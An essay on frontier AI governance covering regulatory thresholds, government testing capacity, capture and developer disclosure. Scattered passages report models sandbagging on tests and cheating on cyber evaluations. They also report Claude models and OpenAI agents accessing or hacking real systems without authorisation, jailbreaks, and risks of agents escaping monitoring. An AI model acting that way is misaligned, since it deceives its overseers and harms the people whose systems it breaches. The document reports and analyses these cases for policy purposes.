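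A government could respond by moving the threshold, but there are good reasons to move it in either direction. It could lower the threshold because smaller training runs now produce capabilities that once needed larger ones, or raise it because the rule covers more and more harmless models and overburdened firms. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* that France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to help their own companies.

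According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the Commission can change the threshold without a new act of parliament, and must do so when technological developments require it. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that, as of April 2026, the Commission had not committed to an update. California has less flexibility because its legislature removed the Attorney General's power to adjust the definitions from the bill. Under the final version, the state's Department of Technology advises the legislature, which would have to amend the law to change them.

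Kumar and Manning also considered a threshold that moves automatically to cover every model trained with at least a tenth of the compute used in the largest training run so far. They expect it to capture a steady 14 to 16 new models a year through 2028, with a wide range of roughly 6 to 35. A regulator could use this estimate to plan its staffing.

Whether a relative threshold is safe depends on what makes a model dangerous. Criminals may gain an advantage mainly when their model is better than the ones defenders use, and in that case it makes sense to focus on the frontier. But a model that can help someone make a biological weapon does not become less dangerous when a larger model appears. A relative threshold would stop covering new models of that kind just as more developers became able to build them.

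### Testing what a model can do

A capability test avoids much of this trouble because it can cover a small model that is unusually good at something dangerous and exempt a large one that isn't. The US government took this approach in an executive order that President Trump signed on 2 June 2026. The order gave agencies led by the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic intelligence, 60 days to develop classified benchmarks for the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models. The NSA's director decides which results make a model a "covered frontier model". Developers take part voluntarily.

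Keeping such tests secret makes sense, because a developer that knew the questions could train its model to do well or badly on them. But secrecy also makes it hard for developers to plan. The law firm Ropes & Gray warns that they may not know in advance whether their models qualify. Another firm, Wilson Sonsini, says the order does not define advanced cyber capabilities, sets no deadline for the government's answer, and provides for sharing results only "as appropriate". A developer would have little basis for challenging a decision. This matters less while the scheme is voluntary, but if Congress added penalties, companies would have to obey a rule without knowing its threshold.

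The benchmarks also measure only cyber capabilities, so they would miss a model whose knowledge of biology made it dangerous. A government could add more tests, but each one needs experts to design it and someone to keep it up to date.

Even a good test can miss an ability. Testers may not find the right way to ask for it, and a developer may later improve the model with fine-tuning or better tools. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (Mehta, 2026) notes that some models can recognise a test and deliberately underperform. A high score is therefore stronger evidence that a model has an ability than a low score is that it lacks one. A full test is also impossible before the model exists. The US order helps by letting developers ask about models still in development, but a company deciding how well to guard a training run needs an answer before the run starts.

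### Attaching the rule to the company

Under entity-based regulation, the government decides which companies to supervise, and the duties cover their AI work as a whole. The regulator doesn't have to decide whether each new version is a separate model or whether a given experiment counts towards a model's training.

A rule triggered by a company's total spending on AI research suits the way the largest developers spend their money. Experiments take up most of their research computing, and a threshold for one training run ignores most of those experiments. With a spending trigger, the regulator could also start supervising a company before it had a frontier model to release.

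A company-wide rule could also cover models that the company never releases. The EU's rules apply to general-purpose models that a company places on the market. The Commission interprets this to include some internal uses, such as a process essential to a service that the company sells. Mehta points out that purely internal tools remain largely outside any formal regime.

Revenue is easy to check, since companies already keep accounts, but it is a poor indicator of what a company is building. A retailer could meet a revenue threshold without training any models, which is why California and New York combine theirs with a compute threshold. Research spending is more relevant but harder to define. Google and Meta also use AI to rank advertisements and recommend videos, and a regulator would need accounting rules to separate spending on these uses from spending on frontier models. Otherwise a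 company could move spending from one category to the other.

A fixed spending threshold also becomes outdated, because the models that fall below it grow more capable over time. SB 1047, an earlier California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, would have covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and cost over $100 million to train, according to a California State Assembly analysis. At Heim and Koessler's prices, $100 million bought about 1.4 × 10^26 operations in 2024. They also reported that the computing power a dollar buys had been doubling about every two years. If that continued, the same sum would buy twice as much by 2026, and better methods would get more capability from each operation.

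Since the 2008 financial crisis, regulators have set stricter rules for banks whose failure would endanger the financial system. Mehta proposes a similar category for AI developers, based on their capabilities, their share of compute, and how many other organisations depend on them. The designation would not depend on any single model, but it would give the regulator considerable discretion. Mehta acknowledges that the United States tightened its designation rules for financial firms in 2023 and proposed to reverse part of this in 2026, so a change of government could also change which AI companies the rules cover.

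Company rules can also miss newcomers. A small team that fine-tunes a powerful open-weight model may have almost no revenue or research budget, and no regulator would think it important to the economy. Yet its model might be as dangerous as one from a large developer.

### Keeping compute as a first filter

The best argument for using compute is that a regulator doesn't have to rely on it alone. Heim and Koessler recommend using a compute threshold only to decide which models deserve a closer look. A developer whose model exceeded the threshold would notify the government and test the model, and the results would determine which safeguards it needed. The EU already uses a similar filter for online services. Platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU have to assess the risks they create, even though reaching that number doesn't in itself make a platform dangerous.

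This answers much of the criticism of compute as a measure of risk. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) agrees that training compute is an even worse guide to risk than capability, and says it should not directly decide high-stakes questions, such as whether a model is safe enough. But a rough measure is good enough for deciding which developers to question, if the questions are not too burdensome, and other measures can then correct it. Heim and Koessler suggest combining compute with capability tests to find the most powerful models, and with the number of users to find the most widely used.

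The filter works best for the largest training runs, which only a few companies can afford and which they have to plan in advance. It is much less reliable for small models that benefit from efficient methods, distillation or a lot of computing power when they are used. A developer whose harmless model crosses the EU's threshold has some extra work and can ask for an exemption. However, the developer has no duty to notify the Commission of systemic risk if a dangerous model stays below the threshold. The Commission can still designate such a model, but only after someone notices what it can do.

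## Concentrated talent and the shortage of expertise in government

Regulators need people who can test AI models to find out what they can do, and few such people work for governments. Companies build almost all the leading models and hire most new researchers, so a public body that wants expertise has to recruit from the industry it supervises or ask that industry for help.

### Where the researchers work

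Companies made 87 of the 95 notable AI models of 2025, and universities working alone made one, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). OpenAI, Google and Alibaba together made 42. John McGinnis's remark that institutions no richer than colleges were doing AI research therefore no longer describes the frontier. The list comes from Epoch AI, whose staff choose models for their technical advances, historical importance or frequent citation, so it doesn't cover every model, and it leaves out research that doesn't end in one. The gap has been wide for years. From 2014 to 2025 Google made 191 notable models, while Stanford and Tsinghua, the most productive universities, made 26 each.

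Most new AI PhDs have also gone to companies. Of those who graduated in the United States and Canada in 2024, 62.75 per cent went into industry and 31.59 per cent into academia, according to Stanford HAI. The share going into government has been below 5 per cent every year since 2010.

Universities have recently regained some of their share of new AI doctoral graduates. Industry's share peaked at 77 per cent in 2022, as Boston notes in *AI in Academia*. The number of graduates then rose by 22 per cent in two years, so companies hired about as many in 2024 as in 2022 despite their smaller share. Stanford HAI found that all the growth went to academia, and therefore none to government.

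Pay is part of the reason. When the think tank IFP drew up a budget for the US government's AI testing centre, it assumed a salary of $195,200 for technical staff, the top of the ordinary federal scale in Washington. It concluded that the centre would have to pay senior researchers more than that to compete with industry, as special federal hiring rules allow. Companies can also offer daily work with unreleased models and enough chips to study them, which no salary can replace.

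### What three governments have built

The UK's AI Security Institute, a research organisation inside a government department, has more than 100 technical staff, £66 million a year, and priority access to more than £1.5 billion of public computing facilities. It evaluated over 30 models between November 2023 and December 2025, according to techUK's *UK AI Security Institute releases inaugural Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025). In July 2026, it and its American counterpart found in a joint assessment that Kimi K3 trailed the leading closed American models in cyber capability. The institute also attacks frontier companies' internal monitoring systems to find their weaknesses.

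The AI Security Institute cannot compel a developer to do anything. When the government was asked whether it would give the institute binding regulatory functions, the minister replied that existing regulators should oversee most AI systems at the point of use (Parallel Parliament, *AI Security Institute*, 2025). In August 2026 the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said the government would consider regulation to force testing before deployment if it needed to, according to ITPro's *Reports*.

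The American body began in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025, and is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. Most people still know it as CAISI. It belongs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department. In August 2024 it reached agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic for access to major new models before and after release. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* describes the agreements as the first of their kind.

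Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed similar agreements in May 2026. By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. The agreements also cover assessments after release, so the total probably includes tests of released models. Developers often give CAISI versions of their models with the safeguards reduced or removed, which lets its staff see what the underlying model can do.

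CAISI operates on $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's budget, the Associated Press reported in *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* also includes a temporary loan, which brings the total to about $15 million this year. It estimates that the British institute has almost six times the money and more than three times the staff.

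IFP estimates that CAISI needs at least $84 million a year to do everything the administration has asked of it. That is about a six-hundredth of what OpenAI has committed to spending on compute in 2026. The White House requested $27 million for the 2027 financial year, close to IFP's estimate for a minimal version of the centre.

The EU has the strongest legal powers. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict their access to the market, and fine a provider up to 3 per cent of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, 2026). The Commission's AI Office sent developers its first formal requests for information on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*).

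The AI Office can demand a model to examine, unlike the government body with the most expertise, but its evaluation unit had only 36 staff when its powers took effect (Stan, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, 2026). Eight think tanks have asked the Commission to raise the number to 160 by 2030. According to AI Founders' *EU AI Act má 36 úředníků* (2026), a Czech commentary on their letter, until then the office will mostly respond to complaints instead of checking companies systematically.

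### How a regulator comes to depend on developers

A testing body without legal powers needs the developer's permission to see a closed model. In 2024 a committee of British MPs found that the UK institute had been unable to get pre-release access to some developers' models, although companies had agreed to provide it at a summit the previous November (Rowe, *MPs on AI*). An institute in this position has a reason to be tactful, because it would lose access it needs if a harsh report made a company slower to share its next model. CAISI could assess Z.AI's GLM-5.2 without the developer's consent because the model is open-weight.

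IFP points out that even with access, testers have to experiment to find the software set-up that brings out a model's highest capabilities. The developer has usually worked with the model for months, so it has a better idea of which set-up to try. Thorough testing also uses a lot of compute. The UK institute warned in July that lower-budget tests may understate cyber risks and that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive", according to MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026).

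Someone then has to interpret the results. A model may score high because it cheated, which the UK institute observed in every one of its cyber evaluations, or low because a question was faulty. Evaluators may need to read hundreds of pages of the model's reasoning to find the cause. A government that can't spare anyone for this has to accept the company's summary. IFP describes briefings to American policymakers as infrequent and, when they happen, "high-level and sanitized".

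Governments can address the shortage by hiring people who already have the expertise, and most of them come from AI companies. The UK institute's chief technology officer, Jade Leung, used to lead the governance team at OpenAI and now also advises the prime minister. The institute's chief scientist and research director have between them led teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. CAISI's head of AI safety, Paul Christiano, led work on model alignment at OpenAI.

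Specialists who join the government from industry can return to industry, taking their knowledge of the government's tests with them. The US nuclear regulator rotates its resident inspectors, but an AI institute could not easily do the same with its specialists because it has only a handful of companies to send them to and few people who could replace them.

### The evidence of capture

Regulatory capture happens when regulation ends up serving the firms it is meant to restrain. It can happen without bribery, because officials who trained with a company's staff, rely on its information and may want to work there one day can come to share its view of which risks matter. Critics of licensing also argue that it protects established firms from new competitors.

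The movement of staff shows that the conditions for capture exist, but not that it has happened. The UK institute relies on the same hires to find flaws in the companies' models. Technical standards are a more direct route for industry influence. *Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2023) describes how the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) writes its standards in committees of experts, most of whom work for companies that will adopt them. Large companies can pay employees to do this full time, while small businesses and public interest groups usually can't. The public has to buy the finished standards to read them.

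Under the version of the EU's AI Act that Hadfield and Clark examined, the Commission could ask private European bodies to write detailed standards, and companies that followed them would count as complying with the law. They thought this left too much to engineers. They argued that a committee can reasonably decide how to stop a boiler exploding, but that courts and elected governments should decide what counts as unfair discrimination by an algorithm.

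Companies also lobby, though not always for weaker oversight. California's legislature raised the revenue threshold in SB 53 after opponents objected, but OpenAI has asked US policymakers to give CAISI more money and support. Private access to senior officials may matter more than public lobbying. According to Transformer, the June decision to restrict exports of Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 resulted from a struggle for influence among presidential advisers, cabinet members and several business leaders. CAISI had apparently tested the model only days before, but its findings seem to have made little difference.

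That decision went against a leading developer, so it is hardly evidence that Anthropic had captured the government. In April, the White House also removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, after four days as CAISI's director, which is hardly evidence of capture either. Transformer attributes his removal partly to the administration's dislike of Anthropic. Burns's successor resigned within months, and the head of NIST has been acting director since.

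CAISI also stopped publishing its assessments in June. Senator Ted Budd (2026) wrote to two White House officials that month about reports that someone had ordered it to stop. In October the administration planned to move three senior CAISI staff to the White House, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). A White House official blamed poor coordination with the Commerce Department. According to the Associated Press, some critics worry that officials might now alter or mute findings in deference to the industry, while others argue that closer ties to the White House could bring CAISI more prominence and money. Outsiders cannot tell whether anyone has softened the results as long as they stay secret.

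CAISI's official duties are also in tension. It tests American models for dangerous capabilities, but it must also guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies" by foreign governments, according to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. Some members of Congress have discussed moving it from the Commerce Department to another department, such as Energy, because Commerce's main purpose is to promote economic growth.

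### How far the British example goes

The British institute is good evidence that a government can hire capable people and run useful tests. Transformer reports that OpenAI's published account of GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's of Mythos and Fable both list several vulnerabilities that the institute found and none that CAISI found. A company has little reason to credit an outside tester with finding flaws that aren't real. The institute also has influence inside government, where it works with agencies such as the National Cyber Security Centre. In October the government announced another £120 million for it.

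This reduces the institute's dependence on developers for methods and interpretation. But developers still give access voluntarily, and Britain relies on them in other ways too. The same October announcement included £100 million for a separate laboratory that will use AI to detect biological threats. OpenAI and Anthropic will give the laboratory up to £200 million in credits for their models, according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026). The credits probably cost the companies less than their face value, but the laboratory may find it hard to do without them once it has built its work around these models.

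Other governments could match the institute's budget more easily than they could recruit a similar staff. If CAISI and the AI Office both grew to the size their supporters want, they would compete with each other, with Britain and with the companies for the same small group of specialists. The United States can also count less on recruits from abroad. Stanford HAI found that the number of AI researchers and developers moving to the country had fallen by 89 per cent since 2017, and that most of the drop was very recent.

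### Regulatory markets

Hadfield and Clark propose "regulatory markets", in which governments let private firms supply much of the expertise. Both had ties to the industry when they wrote. Hadfield was at OpenAI as well as the University of Toronto, and Clark was at Anthropic.

A government would first decide what outcome it wants. This could be a number, such as a maximum rate of fraudulent transactions, or a principle, such as a reasonably low rate of accidents for self-driving cars. Private firms would then apply for licences to act as regulators, and each would have to show that its methods achieve the outcome before getting one. The law would require every company in the regulated industry to buy the services of a licensed regulator, which could write detailed rules, monitor compliance and penalise violations. A private regulator of banks, for example, might build software that continually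 samples a bank's transactions and checks how its AI systems perform. The government would supervise the regulators and make sure they compete fairly.

Hadfield and Clark think the public sector is unlikely to invent better and cheaper ways of checking AI systems, but competition should give private regulators a reason to do so. A private regulator could also pay industry salaries and get licences in several countries, so each government would not need a full team of its own. Elected governments would still decide what outcomes to require, unlike in a system where industry committees write the standards.

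The weak point is that developers choose their regulator. A developer would compare regulators' fees and how much each was likely to delay or restrict its models. If every regulator has a licence, the most lenient one is the most attractive. Stricter regulators would lose customers until they relaxed their rules too, and standards would gradually fall to the lowest level at which the government still grants a licence.

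The government can prevent this if it can tell which regulators are failing. It can do so for card fraud, because there are enough transactions to compare regulators' results every month. Catastrophes are too rare for such comparisons. Suppose a strict regulator keeps the annual chance of a disaster at 1 per cent and a lax one allows 2 per cent. The strict regulator has a 95 per cent chance of getting through five years without a disaster, and the lax one 90 per cent. The government could therefore learn almost nothing from a clean record about which of them was doing its job. It would have to judge their methods directly, and to do that it would need many of the experts whose absence was the reason for the scheme.

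A regulatory market for frontier AI would also have very few customers. Brookings estimates that the fullest duties under California's law apply to only five to eight companies. If only that many had to buy the service, a private regulator that offended one of them could lose a large part of its income. A government could assign regulators to developers, or rotate them every few years, but this would remove some of the competition that is supposed to drive improvement. Hadfield and Clark themselves don't expect regulatory markets to work in all circumstances. These markets look more promising for hiring software or fraud detection, where failures are frequent and there are many customers, than for frontier AI.

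The Great American AI Act, a draft bill in Congress, contains a weaker version of the idea. According to Transformer, CAISI would license independent organisations to audit models, and frontier developers would need a licensed auditor but would not have to follow its recommendations. Because developers could ignore the recommendations, they would have less reason to look for a lenient auditor. The White House may leave even more to the companies. According to Daws's *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (2026), the Director of National Intelligence may let industry leaders set up their own organisation for safety and security standards under the White House's plan for carrying out its accord with six developers.

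## Closed development and what outsiders can learn about it

Keeping a model closed makes it easier for a regulator to intervene in time, because it can ask one company to monitor how people use the model, ban an account or withdraw the model. But that company also decides what everyone else learns about the model's training, test results and accidents, which makes it harder for the regulator to find out when it should intervene.

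### What a developer can do with a model it controls

Because every request passes through known servers, the developer's staff can look for misuse and ban the accounts responsible. Anthropic keeps Claude Fable 5 customers' data for 30 days to study "jailbreaks", prompts that get round a model's safeguards. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reprints an October post in which the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that Anthropic had seen and blocked potential attempts to misuse its models for bioweapons.

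Such monitoring can fail without the developer noticing. In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed an eleven-month gap in its classifiers, the programs that screen conversations for dangerous content. According to a cybersecurity blogger's reading of the disclosure, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company then had to revise an earlier assessment of the risk from known chemical and biological weapons.

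A developer can also withdraw a closed model, as Anthropic did in June 2026 after the Commerce Department restricted exports of Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The order also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the government's letter arrived at 5:21 pm Eastern time on Friday 12 June. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reported the next day that the company had already shut down both models. Fable 5 was only days old, but Anthropic said it had been deployed to hundreds of millions of people.

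The letter gave no details of the security concern. According to PBS, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had told White House officials that same Friday that researchers had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards. Amazon is both an investor in Anthropic and a supplier to it. Anthropic answered that the government had given it only verbal evidence. It said the demonstration it had reviewed revealed a few minor software flaws, all already known, that other public models could also find. It added that the US government and the UK's AI Security Institute had helped test the safeguards in the weeks before the launch.

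Others thought the alarm was justified. David Sacks, formerly President Trump's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of a reckless release, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Trump administration reignites its feud with Anthropic over latest AI models* (2026). The administration and Anthropic were already on bad terms. Semafor's *Anthropic comes to Washington to meet White House officials* (2026) reports that the Pentagon had labelled the company a "supply chain risk" after it refused to allow some military uses of its models.

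Anthropic made Fable 5 widely available again on 30 June, after the administration lifted the restrictions. ABC News' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Claude models after cybersecurity alarm* (2026) reports that the company restored Mythos 5 only to a group of government-approved US organisations. A few days earlier, OpenAI had limited its new GPT-5.6 Sol to government-approved customers at the administration's request.

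The order took effect worldwide within about a day, and Anthropic could reverse the withdrawal in stages eighteen days later. No regulator could do that with a product that customers keep at home. The order was aimed at foreigners, but it also took the models away from Americans, including security teams who were using them to find and fix flaws. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic's AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026) describes their frustration. People in other countries lost access without their own governments having any say.

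The legal tool was partly to blame. Ten days earlier, the president had signed an order on voluntary pre-release vetting, but officials had not finished designing the scheme. The Commerce Department used export controls instead, which the law firm Greenberg Traurig calls an escalation in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*. Export law distinguishes between users by nationality, but a jailbreak works equally well whatever the user's nationality. Anyone judging the export-control order had to weigh the company's description of the flaw against the officials' alarm, with little evidence from either.

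### What the company knows and others don't

Developers disclose little about what they train their models on. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, compiled by researchers at Stanford and other universities, has tracked this and other disclosures since 2023. Its December 2025 edition scored thirteen companies on 100 indicators, which cover how a company builds its main model, what the model can do, and how people use it after release. A company gets one point for each indicator its disclosures satisfy.

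One indicator in Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report*, one of the index's score sheets, covers how the developer acquired its training data. Anthropic got the point because its system card for Claude 4 listed the sources: public web pages, data from third parties, paid contractors, users who had agreed, and material the company generated itself. Readers learn the categories, but not which websites or whose books the company used.

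The average score rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to 40 in 2025. IBM scored 95 in the latest edition, while xAI and the image-generator company Midjourney each scored 14. Companies disclosed least about training data, training compute, and the use and effects of their models after release. Some of the fall may come from changes to the index, which replaced indicators and added Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI. The index rewards companies for disclosing information, whether or not their models are safe.

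Companies publish more about their tests, but readers often have to take the results on trust. In February 2026 Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research, based partly on an internal survey about how the models were used. METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, reviewed the argument with access to some non-public material. It found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a negative one, and that the sample was too small to support much of a conclusion anyway. METR agreed with Anthropic's conclusion because of evidence that had appeared since, but would probably have disagreed based on Anthropic's evidence alone.

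The developer may also be the only one able to discover an accident. On 30 July 2026 Anthropic reported three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. The instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected the models to the open internet. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the company found these cases by searching about 141,000 transcripts, but the search missed a batch. Staff found that batch in August while assembling transcripts for METR, and it contained a fourth incident, from January. They then searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as severe.

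Anthropic did not know for about seven months that its model had broken into someone's system. A law requiring prompt incident reports would not have helped, because the reporting period usually starts when the developer finds out.

A developer also gets to explain an incident first. Mowshowitz quotes Nathan Calvin, of the advocacy group Encode, criticizing Anthropic for a letter to Congress that blamed the misconfiguration "rather than evidence of misaligned goals". Anthropic later backed away from that explanation. By the end of August, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), it was attributing the incidents to poor operational security and to two faults in the models: motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task.

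OpenAI has faced a similar complaint. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky, So8res and Sabien (2026) write that its AI agents began breaking loose inside the company in May and were hacking other companies by July. They say OpenAI acknowledged only part of this at the end of July, and that a METR investigation a month later showed the problem had been much worse than the company had acknowledged. Yudkowsky and his coauthors campaign against building superhuman AI, so they are hardly neutral, but the dates of the disclosures are public.

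Outside testers can publish what they see for themselves. On 4 August the UK's AI Security Institute reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations during the institute's tests. The institute did not need Anthropic to discover the incident because it was running the tests itself. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), published in October, reports that such actions occurred in nine of 43 test runs. The institute had deliberately left internet access on, a practice it has since stopped.

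### Models that never leave the building

In *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, warned that companies could use their most capable systems only internally, to speed up their own research. Each model would help build a stronger one, and outsiders would see neither the progress nor any loss of control over the systems. Apollo also worried that a company could quietly gain a great deal of power this way.

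In mid-July 2026, Anthropic's most capable model was one it had not released. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, calls it only "Model 2" and rates it slightly more capable overall than Claude Mythos 5. The public learned of the model because Anthropic chose to describe it, as it did with the weeks of internal use before Claude Mythos Preview's system card appeared.

Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR, an outside organization, assess the risk that AI agents working inside the companies might escape their control. The assessment was a pilot study, published as *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). METR stated that no redacted information was important to its conclusions, except where it marked otherwise. Participation was voluntary, and xAI did not take part.

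### What the law requires developers to disclose

Since 2025 the EU, California and New York have passed or begun to apply laws that make some of this voluntary disclosure mandatory. Under these laws, developers give most of the sensitive information to officials and much less of it to the public.

| | EU | California | New York |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main public documents | Summary of training data | Safety framework and a report on each new model | Safety framework and a report on each new model |
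| Main documents for officials | Full framework and risk report | Summaries of risks from internal use | Disclosure statements |
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 2 to 15 days, by type | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours |
| Maximum fine | 3% of global turnover or €15 million | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training data. Under the Commission's template, a large developer must list the top tenth of the web domains it scraped, ranked by how much it took from each. A newspaper can learn from this whether its site was a major source, but not which articles the developer used.

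A Code of Practice, published in July 2025, describes one way to comply with the Act. Signatories keep technical documentation ready for the AI Office. If a model poses systemic risk, they also send the office their safety framework and a report explaining why they consider the risk acceptable. They have to publish summaries of these documents only where that helps to assess or reduce the risk. They must file a first report within two days for a disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, and ten days for a death.

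The first signatories included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign. A company that does not sign must still obey the Act, but it has to show its compliance by other means, and officials then have to assess its approach from scratch.

California's SB 53 requires more public disclosure. Large developers must publish a safety framework and follow it, and any developer releasing a new frontier model must publish a report on it at release. A large developer's report must summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk and the role of any outside evaluators. Developers may remove trade secrets and anything that would endanger security, as long as they describe what kind of material they removed and why, and keep the full version for five years.

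SB 53 also covers internal deployment. The framework must explain how the developer manages catastrophic risk from its own use of its models, including the risk that a model evades the company's oversight. The developer sends a summary of its risk assessments to the state's Office of Emergency Services every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it sets. These summaries are exempt from California's public records law. So the office should now learn about models like Model 2, but only what the developer includes in the summary.

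People disagree about how much a company should have to commit to in its framework. Calvin also criticized Anthropic for writing a separate "frontier compliance framework" that was weaker than its main safety policy and had no binding provisions on internal deployment. Amodei defended this as necessary flexibility and said that Anthropic had argued for a stronger SB 53 than the one that passed. A company has good reason to make few firm commitments in a framework that the state can hold it to.

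SB 53 defines a reportable incident narrowly. The definition covers death or injury resulting from loss of control of a model or theft of its weights, catastrophic harm, and a model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring in a way that clearly raises catastrophic risk. A model that breaks into a stranger's computer during a test, without hurting anyone, would probably not count, so Anthropic's disclosures in July and September may have gone beyond what California required. From January 2027, the emergency office must publish an annual summary of the incident reports without naming the companies.

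Employees can fill some of these gaps if they can speak safely. SB 53 requires large developers to set up an anonymous internal reporting channel, and it protects employees who report a serious danger, but only if their job is to assess or manage the risk of critical incidents. An engineer on the data team who discovers a cover-up has to rely on general employment law. New York's RAISE Act has no whistleblower section, so employees there also depend on the state's labour law. In the EU, the general whistleblower directive has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026, and the AI Office runs a channel for anonymous reports.

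Fines in the American states are small for large developers. A developer with $500 million in revenue, California's threshold for a "large" developer, would lose at most 0.2 per cent of it for one violation. The EU can fine a developer 3 per cent of its revenue. Publishing a framework may still constrain a company somewhat, because outsiders can compare the framework with what the company does. In February 2026 The Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking California's SB 53 by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its own framework called for. OpenAI denied it. Only California's Attorney General can take such a case to court. The EU's AI Office began enforcement in August with requests for information, and New York's act does not apply until January.

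### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

METR's work on Anthropic's August risk report is the best public test of what an outsider can learn from a cooperative developer. The 186-page report covers February to July 2026. In it, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment, meaning models that pursue goals their developers did not intend, from "very low" to "low". The report also includes Claude's review of the risk assessment, which is not an outside opinion because Claude is Anthropic's own model.

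Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, thought that Anthropic had revealed a good deal that it did not have to, provided it had not left out the worst. The disclosures included a case of agents running unmonitored and unrestricted with access to sensitive resources. Anthropic removed material from the public version of its report, so readers cannot check whether it left out the worst.

METR could check Anthropic's risk report to some extent. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based on the report's internal version and nothing else from Anthropic. METR called the review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted any passage but did neither, and METR made only minor changes in response to Anthropic's comments.

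Their best guess was that Anthropic was right and the risk of catastrophe was low. But they thought so mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause one, and gave less weight to the company's safeguards and alignment training. That reason is much less reassuring than the word "low" might suggest, since the next model will be more capable. They described the report as "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one.

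METR also came to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested, based on examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version of the document. Outsiders can't examine those examples or judge whether METR read too much into them. Whatever the reason for each redaction, the redactions made Anthropic look safer to the public than to someone who read the whole document.

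Reviewers have sometimes had more to work with. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic supplied an unredacted draft, written answers and interviews with staff. In a review the following March, METR (2026) read five passages that were left out of the public version and received answers to more than two dozen questions. Neither a regulator nor METR could plan around access that varies so much from one review to the next.

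If a company can veto a review, the public sees only the reviews it allows. Anthropic allowed this one even though it was critical, which counts in the company's favour, but it might have blocked a harsher one.

Anthropic changed the terms in October. Six METR employees now work in its offices with nearly the same access as its own staff, and the company cannot veto their conclusions (Boero, *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, 2026). It can still require some redactions (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*, 2026).

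The first results appeared on 5 November. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models had been low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research. A companion study, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

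Readers were still better off than under a veto. METR could say that Anthropic had removed evidence and whether METR's findings depended on that evidence. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. The public therefore knows roughly how much is missing, but still has to trust METR's interpretation of the evidence, and METR acknowledges that much of the evidence had more than one plausible interpretation.

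### Reasons for secrecy and the case for official access

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives two reasons for not publishing everything: some information could help malicious actors, and some is commercially sensitive, such as details of compute and training. The first is a strong reason for withholding a working jailbreak, a weakness in the security of the model weights, or test results that would guide someone making a biological weapon. A description of how the company monitors its agents would also help anyone trying to avoid that monitoring.

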